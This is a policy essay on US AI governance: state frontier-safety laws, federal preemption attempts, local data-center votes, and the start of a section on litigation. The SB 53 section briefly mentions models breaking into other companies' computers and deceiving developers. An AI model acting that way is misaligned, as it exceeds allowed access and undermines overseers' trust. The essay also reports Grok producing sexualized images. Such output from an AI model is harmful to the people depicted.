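Opponents of a decision like this have few ways to challenge it, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual public comment and judicial review. They have to persuade either the president or Congress. In December 2025, Congress left its chip amendment out of the defense bill, so Trump still decided which chips China could buy.

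## Passing state laws and defending them against federal override

California and New York have enacted binding safety rules for the companies that build frontier models, which Congress has not done. California's rules took effect in January 2026, and New York's follow in January 2027. Both laws are much weaker than their sponsors' original bills. The Trump administration has been trying since 2025 to stop states from passing AI laws. It has lost in Congress and won little in court, and its clearest success came from a one-sentence memo to legislators in Utah.

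### Why states moved first

A state bill faces fewer obstacles than a federal one. In 2025 one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers in 38 states, and few state senates let a minority block a vote as easily as the US Senate does. Some states also require committees to decide on bills. Colorado's constitution, for example, requires them to consider every bill on its merits.

One large state can then set the rule for the whole country. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after California's strict exhaust standards, which spread well beyond the state. It works when companies can't afford to leave a state and can't cheaply treat it differently from the rest. About one in eight Americans lives in California, and according to StateScoop, 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are there.

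Some state rules are easier than others for a company to follow in only one state. A developer trains a model once for all its customers, and anyone in the country can read a safety plan on its website. But a company can often change what its product does in a single state. After Minnesota banned AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, xAI's Grok chatbot changed there, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). The California effect should therefore be stronger for rules about disclosure and training than for rules about use.

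### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 in 2024, which covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, describes SB 1047's provisions. Before training began, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down completely. They would have had to hire outside auditors and couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated which models the law covered.

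California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite heavy lobbying from Silicon Valley, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group led by three academics and policy experts to recommend something better. The group's June 2025 report emphasized transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

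Wiener built SB 53 around that report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information when it releases one. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments with each new model. They also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger.

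SB 53 never included the shutdown requirement, the ban on risky releases or the state board. Amendments published about a week before the final votes removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and whistleblower protections for contractors. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident, which may have been the most damaging cut. Under the 2025 text, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Several models broke into other companies' computers in 2026. A developer would probably not have to report such a break-in unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

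Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it focused on the largest models, also applies to its successor, SB 53, so it doesn't explain why he signed the second bill. SB 53 also reserves most of its duties for the largest companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet objected to this, citing DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Newsom's own experts had advised against thresholds based on company size.

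The burden on companies had changed much more. Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that Anthropic gave technical help with the bill and that Wiener held talks with TechNet. The final votes were 57–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate. The veto had also led to a report from Newsom's own experts, which he could cite when he signed SB 53.

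In September 2026, Newsom signed more AI safety bills, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported, according to Byoviral's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores co-wrote the bill, and the super PAC network Leading the Future later spent about $8 million to keep him out of Congress. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Like SB 1047, it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

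Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but only after lawmakers agreed to change it. New York governors often agree to sign a bill if the legislature then passes a "chapter amendment" rewriting it. Hochul wrote that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that technology companies had pressed her hard.

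The amendment that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 replaced nearly the whole text with one close to California's. It removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but it adopted California's narrow definition of an incident.

| Bill | Developers or models covered | Strongest duty | Maximum fine | Main kind of control |
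|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Release rule |
| SB 53 (signed 2025) | Over 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | Disclosure rule |
| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | Over $100 million spent on compute | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million | Release rule |
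| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million | Disclosure rule |

New York's law could still expand. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers pay its costs. In California, a state agency can only recommend that the legislature update the main definitions.

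Large developers also can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names their main owners. This resembles a license, except that the office can't reject a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

SB 53 lost its audit requirement in the last days of the session, and the RAISE Act lost its rule on releasing models after both chambers had approved the bill. People who want to strengthen or weaken a state bill should therefore keep working on it even after it seems certain to pass.

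### What a $1 million fine can do

OpenAI took in roughly $13 billion in 2025. A $1 million fine would be about 0.008% of that, or 40 minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million maximum would be about two hours. SB 1047 tied its fines to the cost of training. If a model trained with $500 million of compute had caused serious harm, its developer could have owed $50 million for a first offense.

Current fines are probably too small to deter a company that expects to gain from breaking the law, though fines for several violations could add up. Bad publicity may worry a developer more, since a company trying to sell shares to the public would not want a state attorney general to prove that it had lied about safety.

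Both laws also go slightly further than an ordinary disclosure rule, because they penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. If a company has promised in its framework not to release a certain kind of model without stronger security, breaking that promise is illegal. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

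### Colorado's retreat

In May 2024, Colorado passed a different kind of law, one that regulated conduct. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and the businesses using them, to prevent algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) calls the law the first comprehensive state AI law.

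The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had doubts when he signed it and asked legislators to revisit it before its February 2026 start date. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators couldn't agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they only postponed the start to June 2026. Technology companies warned that the law would drive business out of the state.

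On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department joined the company's side two weeks later. On April 27, a federal magistrate judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the law until after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1 and passed it 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to Compliance Hub. Governor Polis signed it on May 14.

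The new law takes effect in January 2027 and mainly requires businesses to tell people when automated tools play a material part in important decisions about them. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination. xAI's lawsuit probably hurried the legislature but didn't prompt the change. Polis had wanted to change the law for two years, and the replacement reflected recommendations from a group he convened the previous autumn, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*.

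Colorado's law was harder to defend than California's SB 53 because it put duties on employers, lenders and landlords across the state, while SB 53 regulates a few very large companies. Opponents of Colorado's law also had more time, because the state allowed more than 20 months before it took effect and then delayed it by almost five more. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it.

### Washington tries to override the states

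In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, as part of Trump's budget bill. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz. She then decided that its exceptions were too weak and proposed removing the ban. The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to do so, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

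That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove the ban once he knew he would lose. Many Republicans wanted a national standard, but the ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them with any federal safety rules.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, after Trump called for a single federal standard. Attorneys general from both parties objected again, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".

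The order "does not itself preempt state laws", as VanDruff and Gorecki (2025), in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, point out. It tells federal officials to put pressure on states in other ways:

| Instruction | What followed |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department sets up a task force to sue over state AI laws | The department set it up in January 2026 |
| The Commerce Department lists burdensome state laws | Officials had until March 11, 2026 |
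| Agencies restrict broadband and other grants to states with such laws | No sign of withheld money by mid-June 2026 |
| The FTC explains when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs | The FTC proposed a statement on July 1, 2026 |
| Officials draft a law to override state rules | The White House sent Congress a framework in March 2026 |

The threat to cut grants is legally doubtful. The Supreme Court requires Congress to make the conditions on federal money clear, so a state could argue that the president can't add an AI condition to a broadband program. Fortune (2026) found that states were undeterred, but legislators in a poor rural state may still decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk.

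The order also bars officials drafting the proposed federal law from suggesting that it override state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposal for Congress, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the White House from lobbying against one. Fortune reports that the White House also said it wouldn't target laws that protect consumers and children.

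### The task force's record in court

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. The Justice Department memo announcing it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes Trump's complaint about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on startups. A state law stays in force until a judge blocks it, so the task force must either win in court or pressure legislators into changing the law before a ruling.

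The department has entered at least two cases, both started by xAI. In Colorado, it argued that the state's AI law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their systems affected people of different races or sexes, but it allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* calls this apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the department had not said whether the task force was responsible for the intervention. Colorado replaced the law before any judge ruled on the argument.

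The other case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools. Legislators passed it almost unanimously in May 2026, after the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. xAI sued on July 29, three days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated freedom of speech.

The Justice Department filed a statement on August 18 that cited Trump's order, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department argued that Minnesota's ban was broader than federal law and could apply even to a fake picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It warned that excessive state rules could harm national security. But it took no position on whether the judge should suspend the ban, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing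 xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*.

On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused X.AI's request to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), he accepted that the state had an interest in curbing nudified images. He also thought that a company facing irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. The case continues, so he could still strike the ban down.

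In November the Justice Department formed another task force to coordinate its civil and criminal cases over AI misuse, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Federal lawyers may therefore prosecute people who misuse AI while opposing state laws against the tools those people use.

### How strong the legal theories are

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, but a judge can strike down a state law on that basis only if a federal law conflicts with it or leaves no room for it. Congress has passed no general AI law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this with airlines, where Congress itself overrode state rules.

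The FTC has tried to fill the gap with its old ban on deceptive business practices. It argues that a state can't require a company to change an AI model's truthful answers, because the changed answers would deceive customers. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the agency thinks even Colorado's replacement law may go too far. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, thinks the agency has limited power to override state laws (*The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, 2026). Judges don't have to accept the agency's view, especially since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision.

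In her memo, Bondi also told the task force to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California, which imports nearly all its pork, had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Producers complained that the state was regulating farms in Iowa. The court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it has large effects elsewhere. A law that favored a state's own companies could still be struck down, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat developers alike wherever they are based.

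Free speech challenges may be the bigger threat to disclosure rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court found that this requirement probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make the same argument against having to describe its approach to catastrophic risk. The state would answer that security measures and test results are facts about a product. Legislators can make their laws easier to defend by requiring facts rather than opinions. New York's law also has a clause that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force.

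### One sentence to Utah

The White House has had more effect on Utah's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, which never became law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed it in early 2026. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans, and would have protected whistleblowers. PYMNTS reports that the bill capped penalties at $1 million and cleared its committee unanimously.

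On February 12 the White House sent the state Senate's Republican leader a one-sentence memo. It called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" (White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026) and named no provision that Fiefia could have changed.

Some Republicans resisted. Governor Spencer Cox said states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Republican state lawmakers wrote a joint letter saying they were "deeply concerned" about the pressure, the law firm Mintz (2026) reported. But the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside during the floor debate, and it never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

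HB 286 might have failed anyway, since many bills die at the end of a short session. But a unanimous committee vote followed by a Republican leader's motion to shelve the bill suggests that the memo mattered. This kind of pressure probably works best in states that the president's party controls, where legislators may fear his opposition in a primary, while California's Democrats have little to lose by defying him.

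### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Most people on both sides want Congress to pass some law on AI. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked it in September 2026 to set up a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). The two sides disagree about whether the law should be a floor, which would let states pass stricter rules, or a ceiling, which would stop them from doing so. The House's FRONTIER Act would mix the two, with a ceiling for audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk.

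Supporters of a ceiling argue first that differing state laws are expensive to follow. A company that sells a hiring tool nationwide could face 50 definitions of a "consequential decision", each with its own notices and deadlines. Daniel Castro and two colleagues at a think tank partly funded by technology companies estimated in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022) that 50 different privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. They assumed that every state would pass one, which hasn't happened. Still, complying with different state laws is a real problem for small businesses.

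This argument is much weaker for the few rich companies that build frontier models, especially since New York copied most of California's text. A developer can satisfy both states by following the stricter rule wherever the two differ, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours. That would stop working if one state required something another prohibited, or if a dozen states each demanded a different audit.

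The democratic objection to state rules is stronger. If California's rule governs the whole industry, people in Texas and Ohio live under a law made by legislators they can't vote out. The problem could get worse if California passed a law like SB 1047, since a model too risky to release there might not be released anywhere. California's legislators themselves see the value of a single rule, as SB 53 bars the state's cities and counties from passing their own rules on managing catastrophic risk from frontier models.

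Supporters of a floor reply that people in Texas and Ohio also live with the consequences when no one regulates. A ceiling makes a bad federal rule harder to notice and slower to fix, since no state can try anything else. One cautionary example is mortgage lending, where a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory loans in 2004. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found in *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019) that these banks then made more loans with risky features in the states that had such laws.

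A federal ceiling on state AI rules is easier to defend if the federal standard is strong. Californians would lose little if an equally demanding national law replaced SB 53. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked state rules for ten years and offered Californians nothing in return. An expiry date also helps because it forces Congress to return to the subject, although companies could meanwhile build products that would be expensive to change to meet later rules.

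Both states have prepared for a federal standard. They can let developers meet state incident-reporting rules by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. This spares developers duplicate work, and the states keep their power to demand more if Congress later weakens the federal rule.

Congress found another compromise for car exhaust. Under the Clean Air Act, California can ask for permission to set stricter standards than the federal ones, and other states may copy California's but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules. A similar law for AI would limit the patchwork of state rules while leaving one state free to experiment, but it would give California even more influence over the rest of the country. That state's freedom would also depend on who held power in Washington. In 2025 Congress and Trump revoked several of California's permissions for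 cars and trucks.

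## Using local votes on data centers

Towns and states have more power over data centers than over any other part of the AI industry. A developer can release a new model nationwide without any town's permission, but the large data centers that train and run models need suitable zoning, a grid connection, water and often a tax break. Local or state officials can refuse any of these.

When a community refuses a data center, it limits an input to AI. The president controls the other main limit, on chip exports, so data centers are the only input that ordinary voters can restrict themselves.

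### Who has to approve a data center

If the land isn't zoned for industry, the developer asks the town or county to rezone it. A planning board usually holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and the elected council or county commission decides. In many states, residents who dislike the decision can collect signatures to force a referendum. Officials have wide discretion over rezoning, but if the zoning code already allows data centers, they generally have to approve any project that meets the written standards. A later ban may not stop a developer who already has permits, so it helps people on both sides to check the code before anyone applies.

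Local power varies by state. Ohio's constitution lets cities and villages adopt their own charters, which residents can amend by petition. Texas counties have little say over land use. Hill County passed what appears to be the first county moratorium (a temporary halt) on data centers in Texas. After a lawsuit, it rescinded the measure and gave developers a checklist of requirements instead (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*).

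For electricity, the developer applies to the local utility, which studies whether its power lines and plants can handle the load. A state utility commission usually has to approve special contracts and the rates everyone pays. Governors appoint most commissioners, but voters elect them in about ten states, including Georgia. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Georgia's five-member commission in November for the first time since 1996.

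A commission can discourage projects without refusing them. In July 2025, Ohio's commission ordered the utility AEP Ohio to charge new data centers above 25 megawatts for at least 85% of the power they had requested, even if they used less. Requests to the utility then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. One gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) is enough to power a mid-size city.

A data center gets its water from a local utility or from wells, which may need a permit. State environmental agencies also issue permits for wastewater and generator exhaust.

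State legislatures grant tax breaks on the equipment inside data centers, and local governments can reduce the centers' property taxes. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption will cost about $3.3 billion. James Talarico, the state's newly elected US senator, wants to end the exemption, but that decision belongs to the state legislature. A developer can still build without a tax break, though another state may look cheaper.

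### The votes of November 3, 2026

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers that day, 21 of them in Ohio, and went against the data centers in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists them for the election reference site Ballotpedia:

| What voters did | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Banned data centers outright | 5 | Three of the five were in Ohio |
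| Banned some, mostly large ones | 12 | Eight in Ohio, three in Kansas, one in Maine |
| Paused development for six months | 3 | All in Maine |
| Set conditions or zoning rules | 5 | Grove City, Ohio, must hold a vote on any project above 20 MW |
| Refused a rezoning or a plan for a particular site | 6 | Wilmington, Ohio, refused four rezonings |
| Gave officials non-binding advice | 9 | Seven in Illinois |

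The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Of the other 40 measures, nine were advisory and 31 have legal force.

The Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, counting cooling and other equipment, so 25 MW can run about 17,000 of them. Elon Musk's xAI opened its first Memphis data center in 2024 with 100,000. A 25 MW cap therefore keeps out the sites that frontier developers want, while a bank or hospital could still build one for its own records. (Trapnell counts five outright bans in Ohio, not three, perhaps because Ballotpedia treats bans with narrow exceptions as partial.)

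A six-month moratorium does much less. It mainly gives officials time to write permanent rules before a developer applies. If they don't, the developer is only delayed by six months.

Opponents' record of 40 wins in 41 votes exaggerates how united the country is against data centers, because towns where few people minded them had little reason to hold a vote. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that residents had petitioned for 31 of the 38 measures scheduled as of September. Still, 77% of voters went against data centers, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

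Polls of wider populations also show opposition to data centers. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new ones. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a data center in their community.

Olson's theory of collective action helps explain why this campaign succeeded where campaigns for federal safety rules haven't. The noise and water use affect a few thousand people who live near each other, so each has a large stake and can see whether the neighbors are helping. They can also punish officials quickly. Stanciuc reports that residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 GW, voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

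### Moratoriums for a state or the whole country

A statewide moratorium closes off far more land than a town's ban. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting its own, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The incoming governors of Maine and Georgia, Hannah Pingree and Keisha Lance Bottoms, have called for a pause.

Petitions are harder to use at the state level. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution would ban data centers above 25 MW, but its backers didn't collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July 1. Montminy reports that they are now aiming for November 2027.

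Texas matters most because it has about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to a CNN report cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, predicted that he would lift the halt right after the election. *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026) reports that Hinojosa won and that Abbott had lifted the halt by November 27.

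Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections, but she doesn't take office until January, so developers have several weeks to seek permits. She may also struggle to enforce the moratorium everywhere. No single state office decides whether a project goes ahead, and local officials may resist state limits, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

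In Congress, the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would halt data center construction nationwide. Unlike the local measures, it uses the halt as leverage to get a rule on releasing AI. The bill would also restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without similar safeguards, so that developers couldn't build there instead. Some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium after the midterms, but Trump, who has tried to speed up data center construction, would almost certainly veto one.

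### How much capacity local opposition has stopped

Three organizations publish national counts of blocked, delayed or canceled data center projects. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs, counts blocked and delayed projects together. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. The news site Heatmap and the climate company Relae count only projects canceled after local opposition. Heatmap's counts appear in *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* and *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, and Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) describes Relae's.

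| Quarter of 2026 | Count | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| First | Heatmap, canceled | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Second | Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Heatmap, canceled | Not given | $130 billion |
| Third | Relae, canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap's and Relae's estimates for the third quarter differ by a factor of two. Heatmap thinks even its own is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects Relae counted, denying seven and blocking four through zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five.

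Heatmap reports that data center projects worth at least $260 billion were canceled in the first nine months of 2026, and compares this with the $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend during the year. The comparison, which works out to about a third, overstates the share lost because developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts about $3 trillion in US projects due to start between 2026 and 2030, and the canceled projects come to about 9% of that total.

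Electricity is a better measure of how much AI a site can run. The projects Heatmap counted in the first quarter would have used at least 3.5 GW, which works out to about $12 billion per GW. At that ratio, $260 billion would correspond to roughly 22 GW.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects US data center capacity to grow from 64 GW at the end of 2026 to 90 GW a year later, according to Eastmoney's *美国数据中心抵制声浪愈演愈烈* (2026). Another 52 GW could follow in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). The canceled 22 GW would equal a little over a quarter of the 78 GW that Goldman expects developers to add in 2027 and 2028.

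The real loss is probably much smaller, because developers often propose more sites than they mean to use. Requests to AEP Ohio for power fell by more than half once developers had to pay to make them. In Texas, the September halt covered requests for 474 GW, according to a Tom's Hardware report that Hawking links to. That is more than five times the state's record demand and more than seven times the combined capacity of all data centers in the country.

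Goldman concluded in October that political opposition would have little effect in the short term. It raised its capacity forecast for the end of 2026 by 5 GW and cut the one for the end of 2027 by the same amount. Even if opposition caused the whole cut, 5 GW is only about ten weeks of construction at the pace Goldman expects for 2027.

### Moving data centers or slowing AI

Whether blocking a project slows AI depends on what developers are shortest of. If they are shortest of chips, they can send the chips meant for a blocked site to another, and total compute hardly changes. If they are shortest of sites with enough power, losing one delays them. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman calls the grid AI's biggest bottleneck, so local refusals could start to matter more. But another project on the same grid may use the electricity that the blocked one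 gives up.

Nobody seems to have tracked where canceled projects go, so the evidence is a handful of cases. Microsoft dropped a plan in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected. Three months later, the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant approved 15 more data centers for the company. Microsoft already had a campus there and might have expanded it even if the Caledonia plan had gone ahead.

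Developers blocked in one country can also build in another. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and began allowing a few again in 2022. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, went from almost no data center capacity to about 1.6 GW built or planned by 2024. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports moratoriums in many places around the world, so American developers would have a harder time finding somewhere as convenient.

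A single town's ban mostly changes where a data center goes, but developers would find it harder to move if many states restricted data centers at once. Stanciuc reports a Goldman estimate that the states likely to do so hold about 45% of planned US capacity. Simultaneous moratoriums in Texas, Georgia and Ohio could reduce how much developers build.

Even then, the effect would come late. A large data center takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that will train models in 2027 are already open or under construction. In Texas these include Stargate Frontier, at 1,820 MW, and Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400 MW site meant mostly for Anthropic. Nexus Hubbard is nearly twice the combined size of the projects that Heatmap counted as canceled in the first quarter. A moratorium on new permits would probably not affect either site.

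Input limits also apply regardless of use. A town that refuses a data center makes compute scarcer for careful and reckless developers alike, and for hospitals as well as chatbots. This may slow AI development, but it does little to change what developers build or which safeguards they use.

### The case for building them

Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, gets over a third of its general revenue from taxing them. This money pays for schools and lets the county tax homeowners less. The state legislature's audit commission estimated in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in the state.

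Most of those jobs came from construction. The commission found that a typical data center employs only about 50 people once it opens, so a town gets few lasting jobs for the land the center uses. The argument that data centers bring in tax revenue is stronger, but it weakens with every exemption officials grant to attract the project.

Supporters also argue that the country needs the capacity to stay ahead in AI. Trump said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). A town could accept this argument and still ask why it should bear the noise and water use when the benefits go to the whole country. The usual answer is to pay the town more, which developers can easily afford.

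The effect on electricity bills is more mixed than the campaigns suggest. Ryan Wiser and colleagues found in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025) that prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew most, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. But their data ended in 2024, before the recent surge, and when demand exceeds supply, everyone pays more. The official monitor of PJM, the grid that serves Ohio, Virginia and 11 other states, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing power for 2025–26 to data centers.

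### If developers meet the objections

Voters mostly object to what a data center does to its neighbors. A canvasser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time. Trapnell lists water, land, noise and pressure on the grid among voters' worries. These objections don't depend on whether the models inside are safe, so a developer that resolved them might face little opposition to even the most dangerous model.

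Project Blue in Arizona shows how that can happen. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site. Annexation would have given the data center city water. The developer kept the site, which is outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water. State regulators approved the project's power contract that December.

Concessions don't always work, though. The developers of Project Jarvis, a 1 GW data center in Florida, offered to build their own water facilities and to set the buildings back out of drivers' sight. Heatmap reports that they still lost a key planning board vote, and they withdrew in February 2026 after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed regulating AI. Fixing one problem can also create another, since a developer that builds its own gas plant to protect other customers' bills may anger people who live downwind.

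Hinojosa's conditions for ending a Texas moratorium also concern local effects. Bickerton reports that she wants data center companies to hire union labor and give up non-disclosure agreements. The companies could do both without changing how they train models.

Several federal proposals address only electricity costs. Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act would make large new data centers get their power from sources separate from the public grid. This could slow construction if gas turbines are scarce, or speed it up by letting developers skip the wait for a grid connection. Chris Van Hollen's bill would make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. In March 2026, Trump had large technology companies pledge to cover the cost of their own power, but the pledge is voluntary. The same month, South Dakota enacted a law requiring large data centers to cover infrastructure costs, according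 to Data Center Watch.

People who oppose data centers because they fear advanced AI have a reason to be wary of these bills. If the bills protect households from higher costs, they will also remove the complaint that has brought the most voters to the opposition. For the same reason, supporters of faster AI development may gain more from backing a strict rule on electricity costs than from fighting one town after another.

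## Going to court

Unlike voting down a data center, a lawsuit can make AI models running elsewhere safer, and it doesn't require new legislation. A judge can order a company to change its product, or make the company pay so much for the product's harms that it changes the product voluntarily. The families and states now suing AI companies rely mostly on consumer protection statutes and on rules about negligence and defective products, all much older than chatbots.

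### What a plaintiff has to show

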